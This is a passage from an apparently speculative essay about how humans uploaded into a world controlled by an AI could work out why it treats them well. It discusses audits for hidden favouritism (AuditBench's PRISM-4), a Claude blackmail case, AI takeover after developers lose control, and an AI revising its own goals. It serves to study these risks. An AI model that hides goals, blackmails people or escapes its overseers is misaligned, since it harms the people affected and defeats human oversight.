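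The models in *AuditBench* show that a network can reveal in one role something it hides in another. Each model plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. In one version, PRISM-4 gives only favourable feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and an investigator who just chatted with it rarely noticed. But when the investigator had the network write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

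*If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that the underlying network may also shape what the assistant character does in ways the character isn't aware of. If Claude blackmails someone, we can't immediately conclude that the character is generally unethical, because the network may be producing the blackmail for reasons that have little to do with the character.

For the uploads, the character's preferences are a good guide as long as the network keeps playing that character. If it has played a kind ruler for a thousand years in varied circumstances, the uploads have little practical reason to care about the difference between the character and the network. The network may have no preferences besides those of its characters, in which case there is nothing more to discover. The danger is that something will prompt the network to change roles. Mazeika and colleagues got one model to express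 the preferences of many different politicians just by asking, and a visiting customer might ask the AI to play someone else.

Parts of a network can also conflict without any change of character, as the CoinRun actor and critic did. Only the actor affects what the AI does once it has stopped learning, but until then the critic's estimates will continue to shape the actor, and the AI's behaviour may drift towards what the critic rates highly. So an AI might treat the uploads well today while the part that guides its learning gives them no value.

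### Separating the six explanations from the inside

An investigator with full access could separate some explanations that behaviour alone can't. A trader and an AI that satisfies preferences may treat the uploads identically, but only the trader does so because it expects a buyer. She could copy the network and change the copy's beliefs about buyers, much as Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about graders. She could then see whether the copy still made plans for people's comfort. For an AI carrying out an instruction, she would change its beliefs about what the person who gave the order now wants. Nobody would suffer from a bad result if the copy could only write plans, with no machines to carry them out.

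She might also be able to tell a ban from a dislike by looking at how the AI rejects plans that involve killing. If killing is banned, a plan to kill everyone might score highly before something blocks it, and it would return to the top if she suppressed the block. If the AI dislikes killing, the plan would score badly from the start. But training might have prevented the network from ever forming such a plan. She would then have no score to read, and the distinction might not apply to that network.

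Internal evidence adds most when the investigator is testing the sixth explanation, because even perfectly consistent behaviour could come from habit. The test would be to change what the AI expects to result from uploading people. If it went on uploading them regardless, its expectations would not be driving its actions. If it changed course whenever the expected result changed, it would be hard to call that a habit.

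To tell a love of uploads from a wish to satisfy people, researchers would need to find out which of two closely related representations drives the AI's choices. Training records would help if they included cases in which people were better off not being uploaded. They could also reveal an old instruction. They would be less useful for detecting a trader, because an AI could work out that humans might be worth selling without any training on the subject.

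The uploads can't study the AI's training history or internal workings, because the AI controls its network and any surviving records. Its developers could have studied them before they lost control, but their findings might be out of date. Bostrom points out that an AI may have reasons to change its final goals, and this one has had all the planet's computers available to do so.
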